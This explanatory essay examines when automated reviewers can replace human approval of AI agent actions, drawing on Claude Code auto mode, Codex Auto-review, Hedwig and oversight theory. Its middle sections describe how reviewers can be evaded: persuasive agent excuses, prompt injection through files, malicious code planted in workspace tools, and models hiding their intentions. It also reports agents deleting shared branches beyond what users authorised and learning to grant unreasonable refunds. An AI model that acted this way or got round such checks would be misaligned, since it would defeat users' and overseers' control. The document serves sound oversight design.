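# Reducing human approval in adaptive AI systems: when automated oversight helps and when it removes a needed check

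## Adaptive systems and the places where people check them

An adaptive system changes its own settings, rules or behaviour in response to what it observes while in use. A familiar example is a spam filter that learns from the messages its users delete, and a newer one is the AI agent, a system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Many agents keep a memory of earlier tasks that shapes how they handle later ones.

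Because those actions can do damage, developers often make an agent stop and show an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action. Some adaptive systems now also change how often they ask. Fewer prompts can make a system better or more dangerous, depending on what people were catching when they answered and whether anyone still checks the changes the system makes to itself. The second factor is easier to overlook.

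### The self-adaptation loop

The standard description of how software adapts, MAPE-K, predates today's language models. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) credits IBM with introducing it. The name stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a shared store of knowledge supporting all four steps. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the work users care about, and a managing system, which runs the MAPE-K loop. The managing system collects data about the managed system and its surroundings, works out whether the system is meeting its goals, and, if it isn't, picks a change and makes it.

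Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, describe these steps for small emergency-response drones. Monitoring gathers GPS positions, distances to obstacles and the software's own response times. Analysis compares the current and predicted state with the mission's goals and safety limits. In planning, the drone's software might select an action such as switching off a sensor, or reading it less often to save power, and execution carries out that action.

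The feedback loop typically runs without a person, according to Li and colleagues, though designers can give people a part in any of its steps. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call the removal of humans the primary goal of any feedback control system. Elkhatib and Elhabbash (2021), in *If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?*, objected that the field was getting too good at removing people. Traditionally, a designer listed the possible changes before release and fixed the rule for choosing among them, so a person had in effect reviewed every adaptation in advance. With machine learning, the system may choose among the listed changes while it runs, or even work out the possible changes itself, so the designer's early review covers less and less of what the system will do. Elkhatib and Elhabbash proposed keeping people in the loop "just enough", which included regular checks that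 the goals of the adaptation were still the right ones.

### The same loop in an AI agent

An agent consists of a language model and much ordinary software around it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call that software the harness and include in it the memory, tools, credentials, spending limits and approval gates. The agent monitors by reading the results of its tool calls. The model analyses and plans, and the harness executes the next call if the permissions allow it.

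So far this describes a system that acts. It becomes adaptive when experience changes the agent itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the agent's changeable parts as $\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, meaning the order in which the agent does things. After task number $i$ the agent has a record of what it did, $\tau_i$, and some feedback on how it went, $r_i$. An update function $f$ turns these into the agent that will face the next task:

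$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

Their list of parts omits permissions, but permissions are also part of the harness, and software can rewrite them from experience just as it can rewrite memory.

Some designs visibly separate acting from learning. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) describes Fairy, an agent that operates apps through their screens, with two MAPE-K loops. The fast loop carries out the current task. After the task ends, the slow loop reads the full record, plans what to keep, and writes or overwrites the agent's long-term memory. A person who watched only the fast loop would see every tap on the screen but miss these changes to memory.

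### A refund agent

A hypothetical online shop receives 200 refund requests a day: 90 for less than $20, 70 between $20 and $50, 30 between $50 and $100, and 10 above that. An agent reads each complaint, looks up the order and proposes a refund. At first, a clerk approves or refuses every one. When the clerk has approved 100 refunds in a row within a price band, the agent raises its own limit for refunds that don't need approval to the top of that band. Some weeks later, the limit is $50, so the agent pays 160 refunds a day without the clerk's approval and the clerk sees only the other 40.

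*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that software can safely take over the decision, and that frequent overrides may point to a need for tighter constraints. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expected a similar path. Nearly all treated human approval as today's default, and one, speaking of the energy industry, described building confidence first and then gradually reducing human involvement.

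The experiment closest to the refund agent's situation gives some reason for caution. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversation between users and a customer-service agent with a memory, and gave the agent ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it became much worse. Judging by the logs, the change appeared to come from a single event between rounds 50 and 60. The agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating for it, and learned from this that refunds bring good ratings. The simulation shows that one such refund can change how an agent treats later customers, but a simulated run with a single model can't show how often this would happen in a real shop. The simulated agent also learned from customers' ratings, whereas the shop's agent learns from a clerk's approvals.

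### Actions and adjustments

A person can check an adaptive system's actions and its adjustments. An action is a single step that affects the world, such as refunding a customer $35. An adjustment is a change the system makes to its own rules, thresholds, permissions or memory, such as raising its refund limit from $20 to $50.

A mistaken $35 refund costs the shop $35, but if the agent mistakenly raises the approval threshold from $20 to $50, the clerk stops checking 70 refunds a day, or 2,100 in a 30-day month, until somebody notices. If the shop stops requiring approval for individual refunds under $50 but still has a manager approve each increase in the threshold, it gives up a known and limited amount of checking. If nobody approves the increases either, the agent decides which of its later actions a person will see, so there is no fixed limit on how much checking the shop gives up.

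The clerk's hundred approvals did not amount to approval of the raise. Each time, the clerk decided whether a particular customer should get a refund, and was never asked whether refunds of that size should go through without review. Someone could approve all hundred refunds and still want to keep reviewing them. The agent's record also doesn't show whether the clerk examined each order carefully or approved it without reading.

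Memory can also make a system unsafe, and the change is harder to see. In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received, and gave them to seven models. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that matched past successes but worked against the user or the business. Without the memory, no model gave an unsafe answer. The models were identical in both conditions, so a reviewer who checked only the model would have missed the cause.

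In everyday tools, one click can approve both an action and a lasting change to what the system may do. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asks for approval of a command with a plain "Yes" and a "Yes, and don't ask again". The second option also saves a rule, which for a typical command applies to all future sessions in the same code repository. One word can change how much a rule allows. A wildcard after "git log" allows only commands that show a project's history, while a wildcard after "git" allows every git command, including those that alter or publish the code. Anthropic limits the risk by offering the lasting option only where the prompt can display everything it would allow. The software, not the model, enforces the rules, so an instruction in the conversation can't widen them. In most modes, the agent must also ask before writing to what Anthropic calls protected locations,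 which include the folder that holds these settings. This provides a check on adjustments that is separate from the check on commands. The refund agent has no such check, and its software makes adjustments without anyone choosing "don't ask again".

### Where a person can act

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several different jobs. Strictly, it means that an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting while a person watches and can stop it. A taxonomy by Baum and Laux, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises, treats this as a difference in kind. A person in the loop must contribute before there is any output, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can prevent, modify or override the output. If the shop's clerk goes to lunch, refunds stop under the first arrangement and continue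 under the second. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the on-the-loop role because they hold that judging a system takes some independence from it.

A person can also review actions after the loop, either individually or in aggregate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a related category, "over the loop", for someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It rates approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that approval becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high. Reviewing overall performance remains manageable at high volume, but reviewers notice harm to an individual late.

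Spread over the life of a refund, there are six places to act:

| Point | In the refund shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | A manager sets the top limit and the conditions for raising it | Cases nobody foresaw |
| Approving a plan | A manager agrees to refund all buyers of a faulty kettle | A wrong amount or account in one payment |
| Approving an action | The clerk allows or refuses one refund | A pattern that shows only across many refunds |
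| Watching and interrupting | A supervisor follows the payments live and can pause them | Harm that is over before anyone reacts |
| Reviewing afterwards | An auditor reads a sample of last week's refunds | Whatever falls outside the sample |
| Reversing | The shop recalls a payment or restores the old limit | Money it can no longer recover |

Zhu and Cai point out more generally that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in its details, while someone who sees every tool call may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. Cleland-Huang and colleagues note that people watching a system live are often acting on stale data by the time the display has refreshed and they have taken it in. Reversing a change is also easy to confuse with undoing its effects. Putting the limit back to $20 stops further losses but doesn't recover any of the money the agent paid out when the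 limit was $50.

People can also check adjustments at all six points. For example, the manager can set a maximum for the limit, approve each increase, monitor the limit on a chart, review it every quarter, or restore the previous limit.

### What makes a check real

A person placed at one of these points doesn't necessarily check anything. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. If any of these is missing, approval is mostly a formality. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a stricter definition by Sterz and colleagues, under which a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power (they can change what happens), epistemic access (they know enough about it), self-control (they keep their attention and freedom of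 judgement) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds competence and recommends training with cases known to be wrong.

To judge a refund, the clerk needs information such as the order history and the photograph of the broken kettle. A line reading "refund $35, approve?" is not enough. Cheng and Cheng propose that each request include the state of the task, the proposed action, the system's confidence and the constraints that apply. The clerk also needs enough time to read each case, the competence to recognize a fraudulent claim, and the authority to refuse. Measuring clerks by refunds handled per hour can weaken that authority, and for this reason *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for protecting people from career harm when they override the system.

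People need different information and controls depending on where they check the system. A supervisor watching live payments needs a signal that distinguishes bad refunds from merely unusual ones, and a pause button that works before the bank transfer goes through. An auditor needs a record of the agent's actions rather than its predictions. Someone approving a higher refund limit needs to see the old and new limits, how many more refunds a day would no longer need approval, which approvals the change is based on, and how to undo it. An approval prompt designed for single refunds includes none of these details about the limit change.

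The order of asking and acting also matters. Zhu and Cai observe that if an agent has already taken an irreversible step by the time it asks for approval, the person is receiving a notification and has no control. Attention is the hardest condition to guarantee because it declines after many prompts, most of them harmless, which is known as approval fatigue.

### What approval costs and what it prevents

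At a minute each, 200 refunds take a clerk three hours and twenty minutes a day. A customer who writes in the evening waits until morning. The clerk is probably less attentive at the 180th case than at the tenth, so the check protects the shop less as the queue grows. Cheng and Cheng assume that human intervention cannot be continuous, because that would cancel the gain from automating. But when nobody checks, harm can get through, such as a fraudulent claim, a refund to the wrong account, or a limit that rose because of approvals nobody had thought about. Whether human approval is worthwhile depends on how much the person would have caught, and on whether something cheaper, such as an automated reviewer (software that allows or blocks a proposed action in a person's place), would have caught it too.

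People who study and build adaptive AI systems hold three broad views on human approval. Some think software should take over routine approvals so that people can attend to the few cases that need them. Others think a person should decide before the system takes any consequential action, however good its record looks. A third group thinks much human approval is already a check in name only, so keeping or removing it changes less than the other two groups suppose.

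## The case for handing routine approvals to software

Supporters of automated approval point first to how users respond to permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a coding agent mostly proposes harmless commands, such as running a test, which an attentive user would also approve. Better evidence of inattention is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to disagree with, which must explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that people read plans and often click through commands.

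Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, behave similarly. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which is enough to run almost anything.

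Supporters of automated approval compare it with the supervision people actually keep up, not with a careful reader who studies every command, because few users work that way for long and a check they disable doesn't protect them. When OpenAI trained an agent to review code, it accepted a modest drop in the share of problems the agent found, reasoning that people will bypass a defence that is slow, noisy or cumbersome. Anthropic reports that auto mode, its automated reviewer for Claude Code, stopped far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. If that result holds up, handing approvals to software improves safety as well as saving time.

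Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews each action. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepts the argument about approval fatigue. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) called auto mode a better solution than constant approval requests, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

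Routine approvals also take attention away from other work. If software handled the refund shop's 190 daily refunds of $100 or less, the clerk could spend the same 200 minutes on the ten largest, or 20 minutes each, enough to look at the photograph and telephone the customer. The case is strongest where few actions can do lasting damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, of which Claude judged only 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Requiring human approval for every action would therefore use nearly all of the reviewers' time on the other 99.2%, but removing it entirely would mean finding those 8,000 some other way.

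Work also goes undone while an agent waits for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the older default, a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop to ask something. Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. Anthropic made this comparison itself and didn't describe how it matched the two groups. Developers who chose auto mode may already have been busier, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the changes.

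### A fixed gate

Auto mode's rules don't change in response to a user's approvals, which makes it a fixed gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out what happens to each action the agent proposes:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So do commands that the user has already allowed through a narrow standing rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because developers can inspect them later through version control, the software that records changes to code.
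3. Everything else goes to a second AI model, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. This model first gives a single yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and hands control back to the person. When the agent runs without a screen on which to ask anybody, the software ends the process.

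The quick filter keeps running costs low, while the slower check reduces the number of harmless actions blocked by mistake. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. A false block is usually a minor problem because the agent tries another route instead of waiting for the user. However, the slower check also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

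More than twenty rules define what the reviewer should block by default, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside, running code from untrusted sources and skipping safeguards on shared systems. They also cover attempts by the agent to switch off logging or change its own permission settings. When a user enters auto mode, the software sets aside broad standing permissions that would otherwise let commands skip the reviewer, such as one that allows every Python command.

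The hardest part of the reviewer's job is working out what the user has authorised. The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code). The agent listed branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, though the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Both agents guessed at a detail the user had not supplied, without any hostile aim. The gate should block such guesses when a wrong one would be destructive.

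### What the reviewer reads

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The software removes tool results and everything the agent wrote about those actions.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the reviewer reads because a capable model can write a persuasive excuse. An agent about to delete a folder might claim that the user had implicitly agreed earlier, or that the folder definitely belonged to the agent, and the reviewer might believe it. Tool results pose a separate risk because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file, which is known as prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The reviewer never reads the file, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent. Separate software scans tool results before the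 agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of it.

Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer also received the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Leaving out the tool results also has a drawback. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer's input doesn't show whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

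The design suits coding because the danger of a command is often visible in the command itself, which won't be true in every setting. In the refund shop, a reviewer that saw only the manager's instructions and the line "refund $35 to customer 4417" could stop a payment above the limit, but it couldn't tell a real claim about a broken kettle from an invented one. The evidence is in the customer's complaint and photograph, the sort of outside material that Anthropic's design keeps from the reviewer.

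### The boundary in Codex

OpenAI's version relies more on a sandbox, a set of limits on what a program can reach while it runs. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the standard settings let Codex edit files in its workspace without asking and read many files elsewhere on the machine, but block network access. Codex's configuration folder is read-only, so the agent can't directly rewrite the settings that restrict it.

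When Codex needs to cross one of these limits, it files a request. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, describes a second agent that decides on the request in place of the user. This reviewer handles only actions that would otherwise have stopped for a person's approval. It receives more than Anthropic's reviewer does, including the agent's visible progress messages and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning. With this information and its own read-only checks, it can see where a job's name came from. But it also reads text that an attacker or a mistaken agent may have written, which Anthropic chose to avoid. The two companies haven't published a test that isolates the effect of this choice by running both designs on the same cases.

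Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review therefore cut interruptions from 720 to three, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction OpenAI reports overall.

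Auto-review approves about 99% of the actions that reach it, which is above the 97% that Anthropic treats as a warning sign in human reviewers. You can't tell from an approval rate whether a reviewer, human or model, judges well or approves without checking. That requires testing the reviewer on actions known to be harmful.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking the user's approval into account, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Unlike "don't ask again", this approval doesn't cover similar actions later. Codex also interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same stretch of work.

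Neither gate reviews the actions that its earlier steps let through. OpenAI describes an agent that plants malicious code in a formatting tool installed inside the workspace. Version control often ignores the folder that holds such tools, so it might not show the change, and the code could run outside the sandbox the next time the developer saves a file. This weakens the argument that edits inside a project can safely go unreviewed because version control will reveal them. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

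### A gate that learns

Under a fixed approval rule, a developer who wants to inspect every change to a payment system gets the same approval requests as one quickly building a demonstration. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from each developer when to ask. The researchers first surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Eleven preferred to be consulted at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. The engineers' most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review.

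Hedwig first checks a proposed action against hard constraints. A developer can, for example, forbid the agent from changing files in the live system's folder. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so the model's reasoning can't override it, and past approvals never relax it.

An action that breaks no hard constraint goes to a classifier, a small statistical model that gives it a score. The classifier describes the action with 13 numbers, among them the size of the change, how much else it could affect, whether it touches security, how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions, and how confident the language model claims to be. It uses logistic regression, which in its standard form multiplies each number $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the results to a constant $b$, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

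$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

The weights start from the designers' assumptions. After each decision by the developer, the software adjusts them. With $y = 1$ for an approval, $y = 0$ for a denial and a small step size $\eta$, the standard adjustment is:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,(y - p)\,x_j$$

If the score was 0.7 and the developer refuses, $y - p$ is −0.7, so the features in this action will count less towards approval next time. If the developer approves, the difference is only 0.3, so the weights change less. Hedwig saves separate weights for each code repository.

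In the published demonstration of Hedwig, an action that scores above 0.90 proceeds and appears only in the summary at the end of the session. An action between 0.20 and 0.90 also proceeds, but Hedwig marks it for the developer to inspect afterwards. Below 0.20, the agent stops and asks. These thresholds are permissive, because if the score estimates the chance that the developer would approve, an action at 0.25 goes ahead even though the developer would probably have refused it. The developer can inspect the thresholds, and can withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to functions that other programs call, without erasing the rest of what the system has learned.

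Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks that involved 11 write operations in total. They used two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, rather than real ones. They wrote 20 decisions for each developer and trained Hedwig on each set three times. Claude Code received the same preferences in written instructions. Both systems ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged which operations each invented developer would have wanted to see.

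| Invented developer | Operations that needed a question | Hedwig | Claude Code with written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 of 11 | Asked 6 times, including all 4 | Asked 2 times, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 of 11 | Asked 4 times, none needed | Never asked |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked all the necessary questions (a recall of 1.00), while Claude Code asked half of them (0.50). Claude Code's instructions explicitly told it to raise the kind of change it let through in both of the cases it missed. This supports putting a gate outside the model, since a model can overlook a written instruction. But the advantage comes from only two operations in a single run. Hedwig also started with a training history, and Claude Code did not. The researchers left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, so they tested whether the model would volunteer a question, not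 whether the product's own gate would have stopped the changes. They call the evaluation illustrative and haven't yet run a study with users.

After a permissive history in which the developer approved 19 of 20 actions, Hedwig still asked about four of 11 operations, though none required it. Shukla and colleagues defend this as a deliberate minimum that keeps a check on structural changes even for trusting users. That is a reasonable choice for safety, but this evidence doesn't show that the learned gate can avoid asking such users needless questions.

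The classifier also has problems. It doesn't yet account for whether a change can be undone, which for most purposes should be among the first things a gate checks. It does count the model's confidence in its own proposal, and for all three developers the researchers invented to illustrate the learning (the third had mixed preferences), training made high confidence count more towards approval. Anthropic removes the agent's self-description from its reviewer's input to prevent this influence. The cautious developer refuses risky types of change, so training should have made risk count more against approval, but the published shift is positive, which the paper defines as a push towards approval. Either the sign in the table is wrong or the classifier learned the opposite of the developer's preference.

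Hedwig also infers that users want fewer questions once they have approved at least 90% of actions. A developer who approved 97% of prompts, the overall rate in Claude Code, would meet that threshold even if they had read none of them.

### What experienced users do

People change how they supervise an agent even when the software doesn't adapt to them. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on around 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

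Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something needs correcting, which Anthropic describes as a form of active monitoring. In the terms used earlier, they have moved from being in the loop to being on it. If this is right, supervision has fallen less than approvals have, and a rule requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic argues against such rules for this reason.

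The same figures could also mean that more steps go wrong when nobody approves them, so users have to interrupt to fix mistakes that an earlier refusal would have prevented. Anthropic mentions another possibility, that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the figures may partly reflect who stayed rather than how users changed.

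The reasons users interrupt agents are only modest evidence that they supervise them closely. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions into categories, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), followed by users already having enough help (7%) or wanting to take the next step themselves (7%). Some of the corrections may well have prevented damage, but interruptions also include cases where a user who hadn't been watching comes back, finds the agent stuck and stops it.

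*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never looked through an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results. Several noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an abnormally long run. The sample is small and predates the longer tasks that agents now take on, and these developers mostly handed over small pieces of work that finished quickly. Still, they were experienced users of the kind Anthropic's reading describes, and they supervised mostly before and after the run rather than during it.

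Users who approve fewer actions may still be supervising seriously, but the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't show that anyone was watching. To find out, researchers would need to know how often users interrupted before a harmful action and how often they did so only afterward.

### From option to default

When Anthropic carried out that study, its users began with manual approval and had to choose a looser setting. Auto mode has since become the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on August 14, 2026 (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in at that point. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Auto mode still won't automatically approve a recognised command to delete critical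 folders, or any tool the user has put under an "ask" rule. Users can return to manual approval at any time.

With auto mode, a newcomer now starts with far fewer approval prompts than the beginners in Anthropic's study had. A reviewer still examines the riskier actions, so auto mode isn't the same as full automatic approval. But Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise well because they have learned when to step in, and a first-time user hasn't had the chance to learn that.

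On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would receive notice before the change reached their organisations. Anthropic says it used the test findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but its published safety data cover only Claude Code. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, whereas Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Software that approves routine work has to recognise such actions in settings that have nothing like a project folder.

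OpenAI offers Auto-review as a third option between manual approval and full access. By the end of April 2026, it accounted for most of OpenAI's internal use of Codex's desktop version, measured by the amount of text the models processed. Users still make some decisions themselves, such as whether Codex may operate another application on their computer.

Software now also approves finished work, not only single commands. In November 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* described a trial service in which Claude approves routine pull requests under a policy that the customer's team writes, and refers riskier ones to a person. Anthropic's Claude Code team already works similarly. A classifier sorts each change by risk, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of Anthropic's account. Low-risk changes,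 such as edits to documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need approval from two.

Volume is a major reason to let software handle routine approvals. The number of changes accepted per day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, far too many for people to read line by line. Between June and September, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later had to reverse fell by over 40%. These are again the company's own figures, and a reversal happens only when somebody notices a mistake. Still, they show that a team with extensive tests, staged releases and people on call to undo bad changes can greatly expand approval by software without a visible rise in reversals.

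ITPro reports that Anthropic advises most customers to run the new approval service in an observe-only mode first, and warns that it may miss bugs and security flaws. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

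## The case for keeping a person's decision before the action

Anthropic concedes, in its exception for production infrastructure, that some actions should wait for a person. Defenders of human approval think the same reasoning applies to many other decisions, including those about someone's income or reputation. They argue that some harms can't be undone, that a person can notice things the system wasn't built to represent, that someone must answer for the decision, and that the people it affects are owed a decision they can question.

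If every mistake were cheap to reverse, checking afterwards would be enough, but even the refund shop can't always get its money back. Long tasks make this worse because errors build up before the damaging step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, assume that each step has at least a probability $p$ of being right, provided all the earlier ones were. A run of $L$ steps is then entirely right with a probability of at least $p^L$. If the designer wants that guarantee to be no lower than $\tau$, the longest permissible run between checks is

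$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is a modest 50% chance that every step is correct, the limit is 13 steps between checks. However the checks are spaced, the recommendation is to add one before any serious irreversible action, because a later correction can't undo it.

One argument for keeping a person's decision is that people may notice facts the database has no field for. Suppose a customer asks for $35 back because the kettle gave her child an electric shock. An agent that compares the request with the refund policy would pay her. A clerk would probably pay her too, and then have the kettle taken off sale. Li, Liu and colleagues make a related point formally. If two runs leave identical records but only one stayed true to its goal, a monitor that reads only the record must judge both alike, so it gets one wrong. Adding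 a second monitor that reads the same record doesn't help. The missing information has to come from outside the record, though not necessarily from a person. Software can search a library catalogue to check whether a cited paper exists. People have the advantage when nobody anticipated what to look up, but they lose it if all they see is "refund $35, approve?"

Answering for a decision means having to explain it, correct it if it was wrong and bear the consequences, which software can't do. In a Canadian case that Li, Liu and colleagues cite, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare, and a tribunal refused to let the airline blame its software. The case is weaker support for requiring human approval than it seems, because the airline had to answer for a message that no employee had approved. The best reply from defenders of human approval is that an institution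 can pay compensation without being able to give a reason for its decision. If nobody considered the individual case, the institution can only explain that the rule produced that result.

The right to question a decision also matters most before the decision is carried out. Once an agency has taken someone's money, that person has to find out what happened, get the right form and meet a deadline, often while needing the disputed money.

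### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the concept a philosophical basis and proposes two necessary conditions for it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one of their conditions for meaningful human control tracking. A system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results aren't enough, because the system must also be one that would have acted differently if the reasons or facts had been different. They adapt this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies. The software was reliable only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and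 it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a refund agent that had learned to approve long, polite requests could pay only honest customers for months and still fail the test.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This case fails the tracing condition because nobody meets both requirements.

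Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on doesn't have it. They also reject the view, which they attribute to Peter Asaro and others, that an operator must always decide shortly before each attack. People can exercise control earlier and from a distance, through design, training and limits on where the system operates. Their account therefore supports the demand for human control, but prior approval is one way among several to meet it. Defenders of prior approval still have to show that the other ways fall short in a given setting.

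The account also leaves open whose reasons count. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter reading, under which the system must respond to reasons that really justify an action, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. It also discusses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this draft now, and more distant ones. A system can follow the proximal reasons and fail the distant ones. The refund agent might make every payment exactly as instructed while the shop moves away from its aim of compensating people for real faults, and a clerk who approves payments one at a time would struggle to see that.

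### MiDAS in Michigan

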